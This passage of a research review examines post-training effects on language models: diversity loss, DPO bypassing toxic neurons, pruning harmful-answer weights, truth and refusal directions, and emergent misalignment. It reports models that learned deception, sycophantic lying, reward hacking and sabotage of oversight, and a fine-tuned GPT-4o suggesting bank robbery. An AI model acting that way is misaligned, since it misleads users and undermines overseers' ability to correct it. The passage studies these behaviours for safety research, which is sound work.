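| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The effective number of answers among the 16 samples fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8.

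These averages combine tasks with very different results. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school math problems, DPO raised the Instruct model's variety by 21 per cent of the base value, and RLVR then removed 37 per cent. On a task that asks what a program will output, DPO removed 63 per cent and RLVR removed only 3 per cent.

Stories show the same pattern as Model A's holiday advice. The final Think model scored higher than the base model for distinct word sequences (0.80 against 0.23), but its embedding distance was lower (0.20 against 0.54). The effective number of stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to 2.6. However, when a language model compared the two models' stories, it preferred those from the Think model 97 per cent of the time, so many of the lost stories were probably poor.

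The comparison between the Think and Instruct models is seriously confounded because the Instruct model's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. Variety fell by 62 per cent of the base value and then recovered by 24 points, leaving the net loss of 38 per cent shown in the table. The recovery could come from the broader Instruct data, or from retraining a collapsed model on almost anything different. Apart from the difference in number of sources, the Instruct data also leave out reasoning and add examples of calling software functions.

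The loss measured at each stage also depends on the order of training. SFT had already removed most of the variety from the Think models, so DPO could remove little more, and the figure of 4 per cent does not measure what DPO would do to a base model. The results come from one family of models at one size. The sampling temperature probably didn't exaggerate the losses, because using 0.6 instead of the base model's recommended 1.0 lowered that model's embedding distance by 11 per cent.

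### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers?

For six tasks with automatic checks, Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety among correct answers alone. On GSM8K, the embedding distance among all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model, while the distance among correct answers fell from 0.135 to 0.050. The second drop is about 70 per cent as large as the first, so most of the loss on this task did not come just from removing mistakes.

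The share of the drop that remained among correct answers depends heavily on the task. The researchers calculated it as 83 per cent on an instruction-following test, 57 to 64 per cent on mathematics, 38 per cent on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and less than 10 per cent on HumanEval, another programming set. Shares calculated from their table of averages, as in the GSM8K example, are often higher (65 per cent for the Think model on MBPP) but put the tasks in the same order. All these shares are approximate because variety among correct answers can be measured only on problems where a model gave at least two correct answers, and this excludes more of the hard problems for the base model than for the trained models.

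Variety among correct answers appears to have practical value in majority voting, which draws several answers and keeps the most common one. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and a Think model that had to answer without reasoning were both right about 49 per cent of the time on a single attempt. The RL-Zero model had twice as much variety among its correct answers and gained 15 percentage points from a vote among 16 answers, compared with 7 for the Think model.

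A different approach counts only usable variety. For *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks that describe an input and ask for any function that handles it. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two valid programs count as different if they return different outputs on at least one test input.

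Shypula and colleagues found that preference training made the working programs from models built on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 more alike, but increased their number enough to raise their total variety. Suppose that a base model writes ten programs, of which two work and do different things. If a preference-trained model also writes ten, and nine work but do only four different things, it has still produced twice as many distinct working programs. Preference-trained models also did better on 100 creative writing prompts when another language model judged the quality and similarity of the stories.

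One of their measures for programs can mislead because it counts a working program and a broken one as different. If half of a model's programs work and all the working ones do the same thing, about half of all pairs count as different, even though the model has produced only one kind of working program. Their measure for stories avoids this by giving a pair a low score if either story is poor.

Both studies are consistent with a loss of variety among good answers. Someone who wants 20 different story ideas and can discard the bad ones may still do better with the trained model, at least if it produces good answers much more often. The number of usable answers matters less when many people each ask once and receive nearly the same good answer.

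### Suppressed reasoning and chat templates

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the Think models give similar answers because they write out their reasoning first. They inserted an empty reasoning section before the answer, so that the model had to answer at once. On the 12 tasks other than summarising, the final Think model's average embedding distance stayed at 0.118. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval.

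The researchers conclude that suppressing reasoning never restores variety, but their results for summaries contradict this. Embedding distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32 on one set of summaries, from 0.09 to 0.22 on another and from 0.09 to 0.17 on a third. The summaries also became much worse. The share that a judging model preferred to human-written reference summaries fell from 38 to about 13 per cent on the first set, from 98 to about 50 per cent on the second and from 96 to about 74 per cent on the third. The extra variety may therefore consist largely of bad summaries. The Think models had not been trained to answer without reasoning, which could account for some of the drop in quality.

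The format of the prompt has a clearer effect. Developers usually wrap each request to an assistant in a chat template, fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests with and without the template. The plain request produced more varied answers in 41 of 45 comparisons across nine tasks. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removing the template doubled the embedding distance on one set of short stories, from 0.19 to 0.38. The researchers also asked for a random news item 1,024 times. Most of the headlines were about science when the template was used, while the plain request also produced headlines about sports, health and politics.

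Yun and colleagues then removed the template piece by piece. Replacing its markers with meaningless ones increased variety only a little. Plain labels such as "User" and "Assistant" increased it more, but still not to the level of the bare request. With the full template, the probabilities for the first tokens of an answer were also more concentrated, so the direction of the answer was set sooner.

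Since the model's parameters were the same with and without the template, part of the narrowing must depend on whether a prompt looks like a conversation with an assistant. Text-davinci-002 had similarly spread its probability over many numbers when janus wrote the request as a Python session. Base models normally receive plain prompts and assistants templated ones, so a difference between them may come from the template rather than from training. Leaving out the template can also make answers worse, since Yun and colleagues found that models do less well at mathematics and following instructions when the prompt format differs from the one used in fine-tuning. Rambling answers can also raise variety as measured by embedding distance.

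### Sameness in fiction, ideas and opinions

Character names can be used to measure variety in fiction without embeddings. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German from 20 models, some generated under ordinary conditions and the rest in tests of ways to reduce repetition. In the main experiments, each story had to include five given images or words in order, which kept the plots comparable.

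Under ordinary conditions, two characters picked at random from one model's stories had the same name 7.3 per cent of the time on average, about the rate expected if the model chose evenly among 14 names. A model's most common name typically belonged to more than a fifth of its named characters. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the most frequent names in all four languages. Leo was also the most popular name in the French civil registry data, but it accounted for 16.6 per cent of the models' French characters and only 0.7 per cent of births. In the other languages, none of the models' five most common names was in the registry's top five.

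Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested four model families with and without reasoning, and turning it on did not reduce the repetition in any of them. Their study compares finished models, so it cannot show which training stage caused the repetition. They cite Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one recurring pattern, a lighthouse and a character called Elias, to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of an open model. That model could have learned the pattern from those stories, but their presence doesn't explain why the pattern came to dominate so many other possible stories.

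Models from different developers also produce similar outputs. Karouzos and colleagues report that *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found highly similar outputs across many model families and sizes. A person who asks a second model for a fresh suggestion may therefore get the first model's answer again.

These habits can also reduce the variety in what people write with AI, even when the AI helps each writer. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, summarise an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024) in which help from AI could improve the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. Anderson and colleagues (2024) found that people using ChatGPT produced more ideas, in more detail, than people using another creativity support tool, but the ideas differed less from user to user.

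Neither result isolates the effect of post-training, since any shared source of suggestions could make people's work more similar. Padmakumar and He (2024) provide a more direct test by comparing essays people wrote with an RLHF-trained model to essays written with a base model. Shypula and colleagues report that, in that study, the essays written with the RLHF-trained model were less varied according to embedding measures.

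Opinions narrowed sharply in the Olmo 3 study. On PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested topics, the final Think and Instruct models each kept only 22 per cent of the base model's embedding distance. The base model had a contradiction score of 1.09 and the Think model 1.04, which means that each model's answers to the same prompt still contradicted one another slightly on balance. The Instruct model scored 0.95. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the Think model's contradictions reflected different viewpoints or incoherence. The scores also don't show which opinions disappeared. To find out, researchers would have to identify the position taken in each answer and compare the mix with the views of a real population.

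### Models that are too varied

Skobelev and colleagues compare models with real populations by how often answers match, not by which views the answers express. They divide the model's collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question are the same, by the population's. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied, which they call over-dispersion.

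Suppose 80 per cent of people answer yes to a question and 20 per cent answer no. Two people then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model that always says yes always agrees with itself, so its ratio is 1/0.68, or 1.47. A model that says yes 60 per cent of the time agrees with itself with probability 0.52, so its ratio is 0.76 and its answers are more varied than people's. The ratio does not measure accuracy, because a model that says yes only 20 per cent of the time would also score a perfect 1.

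The researchers tested four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families on three opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and listed the possible answers. For three of the models, the human groups' effective number of answers was a median of 1.6 to 2.9 times the model's. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started closest to the human level. The researchers then fine-tuned all four models on real survey responses. Fine-tuning on a small amount of data made Qwen3.5-2B much too uniform on all three surveys, with a median ratio of 2.2 on one of them. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, every model was within 10 per cent of the human level on every survey.

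The results for programs were more mixed. The researchers compared the models' programs with people's solutions to the same problems by counting the changes needed to turn one program's structure into another's. Before fine-tuning on the human solutions, both Gemma models' programs were less varied than people's and both Qwen models' were more varied, with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64, where 1 matches human variety. Fine-tuning moved all four models closer to 1. The Qwen models had already been through post-training, so post-training does not always leave a model less varied than people.

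Skobelev and colleagues explain how errors in fitting a target can push variety in either direction. Let p be the target distribution, q the distribution after one training run, C the collision probability and b the difference between the average q over many runs and p. Then

average C(q) − C(p) = variance of q between runs + Σ bᵢ² + 2 Σ pᵢ bᵢ.

The first two terms are never negative, so they can only make the model less varied. The last term is negative when the model gives too little probability to the target's most common answers. For the model that says yes 60 per cent of the time, b is −0.2 for yes and +0.2 for no. If every run produces this model, the variance is zero, the second term is 0.08 and the last is −0.24. The three terms add up to −0.16, which equals 0.52 − 0.68. In simulations with artificial languages, small models trained from random parameters were too varied when they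 had very little training data and usually not varied enough when they had more.

The researchers also prove that the gap between C(q) and C(p) is at most the square root of D(p ‖ q), the KL divergence from the target to the model in natural logarithms. A model that fits the target almost perfectly must therefore have almost the right variety. The bound is loose, since a divergence of 0.04 still allows a gap of 0.2. It also applies only to the distribution that supplied the training data, so if a developer fine-tunes a model on answers that are all alike, a perfect fit will make the model's answers alike too. That could explain why the Think models lost so much variety at SFT, where two teachers supplied all the reasoning examples.

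### Is reinforcement learning the main cause?

An early comparison of training stages, *Understanding the effects of RLHF on LLM generalisation and diversity* (Kirk and colleagues, 2024), found that reinforcement learning reduced variety. According to Shypula and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models to summarise text, first with SFT and then with PPO, and PPO made the summaries less varied in both wording and embeddings. Skobelev and colleagues add that summaries of different texts also became more alike, but that the study found no meaningful difference in variety for instruction following.

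Later studies differ on which stage removes the most variety. Karouzos and colleagues cite one that attributes the largest loss in storytelling to DPO, another that attributes losses in creative tasks to reward-based training, and a third that attributes losses in reasoning to SFT. Their own results contradict any general claim that reinforcement learning is the main cause. In the Think models, SFT accounted for most of the loss, and the reinforcement learning that followed slightly increased variety. In the Instruct models, SFT and DPO together removed 61 per cent of the base model's variety, while reinforcement learning removed 5 per cent. But these models learned from verifiable rewards, so the study does not test RLHF with a reward model trained on human comparisons, and its results do not contradict Kirk and colleagues' finding for summaries.

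The RL-Zero result is weaker evidence than the figure of 93 per cent suggests, because most of these models had learned little. On one attempt, the base model solved 56 per cent of GSM8K problems, the RL-Zero models solved between 50 and 61 per cent, and the final Think model solved 93 per cent. A model whose behaviour has barely changed should keep most of its variety. In other RLVR experiments, accuracy improved greatly but pass@k was lower at large k.

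After longer training on programming, one RL-Zero model solved about two-thirds of HumanEval problems on a single attempt, compared with at most 18 per cent for the base model. Its programs as a whole remained as varied as the base model's, but the distance between correct programs, measured with a code embedding model, fell from 0.168 to 0.124, almost the same as the final Think model's 0.126. The drop was much smaller when measured by program structure, from 0.590 to 0.576. This is only one model on one task, but it suggests that reinforcement learning alone can make a model's working solutions less varied when it teaches the model to produce many more of them.

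The stage where variety drops can also differ from the stage where the narrowing began. DeepSeek-R1, one of the two teachers for the Think models' SFT, had already been through RLVR. That training may have made its answers more alike, and the Think models would then have picked up the sameness by imitating them. The same problem applies to text-davinci-002, which was trained on highly scored samples from earlier models. To separate the effect of SFT from that of the teacher's reinforcement learning, researchers could fine-tune copies of one base model on equally good answers from the same teacher, using answers written before its reinforcement learning for some copies and answers written afterwards for the others.

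## What the model retains of suppressed behaviour

Samples from ordinary prompts cannot show whether a model has lost an ability or only stopped using it, so researchers also examine its parameters and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text).

### Probes, weight comparisons and interventions

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer takes this list as input and adds to its values. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these lists, or activations. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the text is, for example, toxic or false. The weights also define a direction, and moving the activations along it raises the probe's estimate. If a probe works on new texts, the activations contain information about the concept, or about something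 that usually accompanies it, but the model may not use that information when it writes.

A probe can fail to read information that a model still holds. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained the openly available model Gemma-2-9B on a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model earns a reward for telling an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu then trained a probe to read the bit from the model's activations in conversations with allies. In conversations with rivals, the probe's AUROC was 0.006. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random 1 above a random 0, so guessing gives 0.5, and this probe almost always ranked them the wrong way round. It could have learned to read the answer the model should give instead of the true bit, since the two are the same with allies and opposite with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation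 read the true bit perfectly from the same activations.

The second probe had about twice as many training examples and may have read only a copy of the bit from the prompt. Jayabahu claims that the truth was still readable, not that the model believed or used it.

Researchers can also compare a component's weights before and after training using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A similarity close to 1 shows that the component is largely intact. But small changes to millions of weights can add up to a large change in behaviour, and an intact component has no effect if the rest of the network no longer activates it.

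Interventions test whether part of a model causes a behaviour. Activation steering adds a direction to the model's activations or subtracts one from them, activation patching copies activations from one run or model into another, and pruning sets chosen weights to zero. If the output changes, the altered part affects the behaviour, at least in combination with the rest of the network. However, a strong intervention can push a model into states it would never reach otherwise.

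### Toxicity in GPT-2 before and after DPO

Lee, Bai and colleagues combined these methods in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) to study how DPO makes a model less toxic. They used GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters and 24 layers. They first trained a probe on 561,808 online comments labelled as toxic or not, and the probe classified 94 per cent of the held-out comments correctly.

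They then searched the network for components that write in the probe's direction. Each layer of GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons of the relevant kind. Neuron i has a key vector kᵢ, which determines when it is active, and a value vector vᵢ, which it adds to the residual stream x. Together, a layer's neurons add

Σ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ,

where σ is a function that lets large positive numbers through almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones to nearly zero. Lee and colleagues picked the 128 value vectors most similar to the probe's direction. The ones they inspected made insults, swear words or sexual terms more likely.

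To check that these vectors affected the model's output, the researchers gave it 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke very toxic text. The continuations averaged 0.453 on an automatic toxicity detector. Subtracting a single toxic value vector from the last layer's activations lowered the score to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245.

For DPO, they generated 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 produced the preferred continuation by always choosing its most likely token. For the rejected continuation, they used the probe to push GPT-2 toward toxic text. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs, lowered the toxicity score to 0.208, and made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

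The weights had barely changed, and every set of parameters in the trained model, including the toxic value vectors and their keys, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original. But the toxic neurons were less active, because changes in earlier layers had shifted the residual stream away from the region that activates them. Suppose a prompt originally gives x · k = 0.5 for a toxic neuron, which makes its activation about 0.35. If the shift changes x · k to −0.1, the activation falls to about −0.05, and the neuron adds almost nothing toxic even though k and v are unchanged.

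Lee and colleagues traced the shift to tiny changes in many value vectors. Most of these vectors moved in the opposite direction to the shift but still contributed to it. This is because most neurons are inactive on any given prompt, and GPT-2's activation function σ gives an inactive neuron a small negative activation instead of zero, which reverses the direction of its value vector's change. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty built into DPO favours many small changes over a few large ones.

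They conclude that DPO bypassed the toxic components without erasing them, and they confirmed in their model that this kind of suppression can be reversed. The experiment was small and unusually clean, since every pair contrasted toxic with non-toxic text and the toxic half was generated using the same probe that identified the toxic vectors. Ordinary preference data mixes toxicity with many other qualities.

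### How much the toxic neurons explain

Lee and other researchers later tested this explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024). They ran DPO on GPT-2 medium and three newer models, then identified the 256 neurons in each whose value vectors were most similar to a toxicity probe. In each original model, they set only these neurons to their average activations after DPO. If DPO reduced toxicity mainly by making toxic neurons less active, this change should have reduced it nearly as much as DPO did.

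| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24 per cent of the reduction in GPT-2 medium but only about 3 per cent in Llama and 2.5 per cent in Gemma. (GPT-2's scores differ from those in the earlier study because the researchers used another toxicity detector.)

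The rest of the effect came from small changes throughout the network. In each model, 52 to 58 per cent of neurons began to write less in the toxic direction and nearly all the others began to write more, for a net reduction. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that contributed to the reduction into four groups, by whether the value vector points toward or away from toxicity and whether the activation was originally positive or negative. A neuron that points away from toxicity contributes by becoming more active. The original explanation covered only neurons that point toward toxicity and were already active.

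Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two models and slightly less in the other two. The larger reductions are expected because this test leaves out the neurons that DPO had moved the wrong way. The value vectors before and after training again had a cosine similarity of 0.99, so the evidence still supports the claim that DPO left toxic components in place. In the revised account, DPO avoids toxic text by readjusting the whole network, and reduced activation of toxic neurons plays only a minor part in newer models.

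### A shared mechanism for harmful answers

Toxic words are a small part of what developers try to suppress. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that a model needs in order to comply with harmful requests such as writing malware. They scored each weight W by

W × ∂L/∂W,

where L is the negative logarithm of the probability of a harmful answer. The score estimates how much L would change if W were zero. They then pruned the weights that most supported harmful answers, but kept any that were also important for ordinary tasks.

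Pruning about 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion parameters) sharply reduced harmful answers. The reduction remained when the researchers prevented the model from refusing, and the model then often produced incoherent text instead of a usable harmful answer. The pruned models kept most of their general abilities. Their ability to follow instructions declined the most, partly because they refused too often, including when asked harmless questions about personal finance.

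The same weights supported several kinds of harm. When Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights identified from malware requests, the model also produced less hate speech and fewer instructions for physical harm, even though they had removed overlapping prompts. The weights for harmful answers barely overlapped with those for trivia questions. The researchers could not isolate factual knowledge with the same method, so the method doesn't make every ability look separable.

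Post-training seems to create much of this separation. Orgad and colleagues pruned increasing numbers of weights and compared the drop in harmful answers with the drop in accuracy on trivia. In post-trained models, harmful answers declined long before general ability did. In their pretrained counterparts, the two fell more closely together. In Olmo 3, the family in which Karouzos and colleagues measured variety, pruning reduced harmful answers from the SFT model mainly by making it refuse. From the DPO stage onward, pruning also damaged the model's ability to produce harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that without a controlled experiment they cannot fully distinguish the effect of safety training from that of further training in general. But Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction tuning without explicit safety training, showed no separation once they prevented it from refusing.

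Yang and colleagues asked which neurons account for the change made by DPO and found that it was widespread, while Orgad and colleagues asked which weights the finished model needs to produce harmful answers and found only a few. These findings are compatible because a change can spread over a whole network and still leave one function dependent on a small part of it. Those few weights are not sufficient for harmful answers, since a model stripped of all its other weights cannot write coherently.

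Orgad and colleagues also tested whether models still understand harm after pruning removes much of their ability to write harmful answers. The pruned models often refused at first when asked to tell harmful requests from harmless ones or explain what was wrong with them, but both abilities were largely intact when the researchers prevented the refusals. Producing, detecting, explaining and refusing harmful content relied on mostly different weights. These results suggest that recognizing harm does not depend on being able to produce it.

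### Truth and refusal before and after post-training

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with versions that had been through SFT or full post-training. To study simple facts, the researchers paired a true statement about a city's location with a false one that differed only in the city. They copied activations from the true case into the false one, one position at a time, and recorded where this changed the model's verdict from false to true. The resulting maps for Llama-3.1-8B and its fully post-trained version correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. Activations copied from the base model into the post-trained models nearly always worked too, but copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training had therefore kept the base model's way of representing facts and added new ones.

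The direction separating true statements from false ones in the model's activations was also very similar before and after post-training. On six datasets, a probe trained on the base model's activations classified the fully post-trained model's activations about as well as a probe trained on the post-trained model itself, with differences between −2.3 and +3.8 percentage points. Adding or subtracting the base model's truth direction reversed the post-trained model's true-or-false answers about as effectively as using its own.

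Du and colleagues measured these activations just before the model answered "TRUE" or "FALSE". Because a correct answer matches the truth, their direction may partly represent the word the model was about to produce, not only whether the statement was true. Jayabahu's rival game shows that these two possibilities can be distinguished when a model lies, but Du and colleagues did not test lies.

Refusal changed much more. Adding the post-trained Llama model's own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request in the test, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8 per cent. The result was less clear for the SFT version, where the base model's direction raised refusals of harmless requests from 1 to 85 per cent. The base model already refused about a fifth of harmful requests. Post-training seems to have built on this existing tendency while substantially changing how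 the model represents refusal.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied sycophantic lying, which post-training can encourage. They asked a model a science question, then asked it again after a supposed expert had endorsed a different answer, and counted a switch to the expert's answer as a sycophantic lie. Probes trained on other kinds of true and false statements detected these lies moderately well in the base versions of two Llama models, with an AUROC of 0.74 for each. After post-training, the AUROC fell to 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

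The model still held information about truth despite the drop, since a probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did well on each of them, including sycophancy. Post-training had made the model represent sycophantic lies less like ordinary falsehoods, so a detector trained only on simple facts would miss many of them. Some of the "lies" may also have been changes of mind, since deferring to someone with a doctorate in mathematics is not always dishonest.

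Steering experiments again showed that a model can contain information it does not use. Ying and colleagues found that steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made a model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Steering along the most general truth direction, which worked as a probe for every kind, slightly reduced performance. A direction that detects falsehood well may therefore be of little use for making the model honest.

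### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to general questions after fine-tuning on 6,000 programming tasks answered with insecure code.

OpenAI researchers extended this result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and tested the resulting models on 44 general prompts. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when a user needed money quickly. Training on correct answers to the same questions had no such effect. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. A version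 of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests also became misaligned.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. The researchers trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers, and the model became more misaligned as training went on. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

#### The toxic persona feature

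To see what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation into a few features from a dictionary of 2.1 million. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data because they expected the important representations to form during pretraining. They then selected the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most after training on bad examples, steered the model with each one, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

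The strongest feature responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so the researchers called it the toxic persona. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In their main comparison, the rise in this feature perfectly separated aligned from misaligned models. The rise was already visible when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, too few for misalignment to show up on the ordinary test. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm or satire. None of the ten reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any fine-tuned model.

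Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model many personas, and that training on bad advice strengthens those likely to give it. The misbehaviour spreads because these personas also behave badly in other ways. Suppose a model starts with odds of 999 to 1 in favour of a helpful persona over a malicious one, and the malicious persona is 50 times as likely to write a given piece of bad advice. If the model updated like an ideal Bayesian reasoner, two examples would raise the malicious persona's probability from 0.1 to about 71 per cent, and a third would raise it above 99 per cent. Fine-tuning makes many small changes to the parameters and is far less efficient, but it can shift probability in the same direction.

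Orgad and colleagues found further evidence that narrow training relies on parts of the model shared between subjects. They identified weights linked to emergent misalignment and pruned them from a model before fine-tuning it on bad medical, financial or sports advice. The pruned model still learned to give the bad advice but misbehaved less on other subjects. Pruning weights identified from one subject usually also reduced the spread of misbehaviour after training on another. Pruning the weights that support harmful answers in general did not have the same effect, so these were different weights.

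#### Cheating for reward

Reward hacking, such as cheating on an automatic check, can also lead to broader misbehaviour. A model that OpenAI trained to cheat on real programming problems scored zero for misalignment on the main test, but it became more deceptive, made up more information and was more likely to sabotage oversight. Its toxic persona feature was also more active.

Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) links reward hacking to emergent misalignment in production training rather than in training on specially written bad advice. Jayabahu cites it as documenting models that learned to deceive because training rewarded deception. Together with OpenAI's experiment, it suggests that a flawed reward can affect a model's behaviour beyond the task the reward was meant to measure.

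### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is meant to stop a bad trait from spreading by asking for it during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on math problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." before every training example and removed it for testing, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

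The method also worked on emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code, on reward hacking and on answers expressing unpopular tastes in art and music, which had also caused some misalignment. Telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant made it much less misaligned when it was later given ordinary prompts. It still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and displayed it without the instruction. The instruction had to describe the unwanted trait, since a similar prompt that only mentioned writing code did not reduce the misalignment.

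Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. In a simple model with one score per answer, a training example raises the score of its answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the answer's current probability. If a Spanish answer has a probability of 1 per cent, the increase is proportional to 0.99, but if an instruction to speak Spanish raises that probability to 99 per cent, the increase is proportional to only 0.01.

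One experiment supports this explanation. The researchers taught a model to associate the name Alice with capital letters and Bob with Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned them, so an instruction has to bring out a trait to protect against it.

A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), tested the idea on training that favoured playful, brief answers. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as it did under ordinary training, but its answers got hardly any shorter.

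Tan and colleagues found that some system prompts, the standing instructions given before a conversation, still brought out broad misalignment in inoculated models. One reason could be that training ties the trait to certain contexts instead of preventing the model from learning it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment that certain contexts still trigger. A good score under neutral prompts is therefore weak evidence that the trait is gone.

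### Is the behaviour selected or newly learned?

The clearest evidence that training selects existing behaviour is that the relevant component can be found before training begins. GPT-2 had its toxic vectors before DPO, and adding the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o misbehave before it was trained on any of the bad advice. Orgad and colleagues found that removing existing weights limited how far later misbehaviour spread.

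Other evidence for selection is less decisive. Wang and colleagues note that reinforcement learning gives a model only one number per answer, far less information than a written example contains. Because it can still cause broad misalignment, they suggest that the model may already contain a suitable representation. They also retrained a misaligned model on secure code for 35 small steps, after which only 0.1 per cent of its answers counted as misaligned. This fits the idea that training had switched the model between existing personas, but a shallow, newly learned habit could also disappear that quickly.

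Wang and colleagues' search for persona features was biased toward representations that existed before fine-tuning. Their autoencoder learned its dictionary from pretraining text, so it might miss features that fine-tuning created. Their steering results show that the toxic persona existed beforehand and affects behaviour, but they do not rule out that fine-tuning also added something new.

Post-training does add some things. Du and colleagues found new representations of facts and a substantially different refusal direction, and the weights behind harmful answers became easier to separate as post-training went on. The inoculated models learned to write insecure code in ordinary use, even though they hardly became malicious in general. GPT-4o could presumably write insecure code before this training, so it may mainly have learned when to do so, which is a change in disposition more than in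 ability.

Selection therefore explains the broad misbehaviour better than it explains the narrow habits or the reorganization of refusal. Most of the evidence for selection comes from short training runs, such as 6,000 preference pairs for GPT-2 and 6,000 examples of bad advice for GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues warn that longer post-training may change a model's representations too much for a standard sparse autoencoder to track, so new learning could matter more there than these experiments suggest.

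## Whether a model needs to have learned about lying and harm

Post-training tends to bypass a model's knowledge of bad behaviour without erasing it, so a developer who wants a model without that knowledge has to change the pretraining data. Whether this is wise depends on what the model would have used the knowledge for.

### What honest tasks require

Suppose a user shows an assistant a message from someone who claims to work for her bank and wants her to move her savings to a "safe account". To recognize that the sender may be lying and warn her, the assistant needs the concept of deception and some idea of how such frauds usually work. It can do this without any inclination to deceive, and perhaps without being able to write a convincing fraudulent message. Orgad and colleagues' pruned models could still recognize and explain harmful requests after losing much of their ability to fulfil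 them.

Judging content also depends mainly on understanding what harm is. A model that screens forum posts has to tell a threat from a joke, so it needs to have learned from examples of slang and insinuation. On hazardous subjects it also needs some facts, but recognizing that a question about a virus is dangerous takes much less knowledge than answering it.

A credible villain is harder to write, because a con man's speech has to contain lies that would fool a listener. A model needs the ability to lie to write that speech, but it doesn't need a tendency to lie. It also needs few dangerous facts, since a fictional poisoner can frighten readers even if the story contains no working recipe for poison.

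A model can notice that it is writing something false only by comparing the statement with what it otherwise represents as true. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about toxicity in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They suggest that people often give offence because they don't know the many ways a remark can be toxic, and that a model that understands toxicity better might be more aware of its own. Such knowledge makes correction possible but does not ensure it, since it is also possible to make a statement while knowing that it is false.

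The last argument is that training needs examples of what to avoid. DPO needs rejected answers, and reinforcement learning can directly penalize only the answers that a model produces. But a person or another model can write the rejected answers for DPO, so the need for examples doesn't mean that the model must have seen the behaviour in pretraining.

| Task | Concept of deception or harm | Dangerous facts | Ability to do it |
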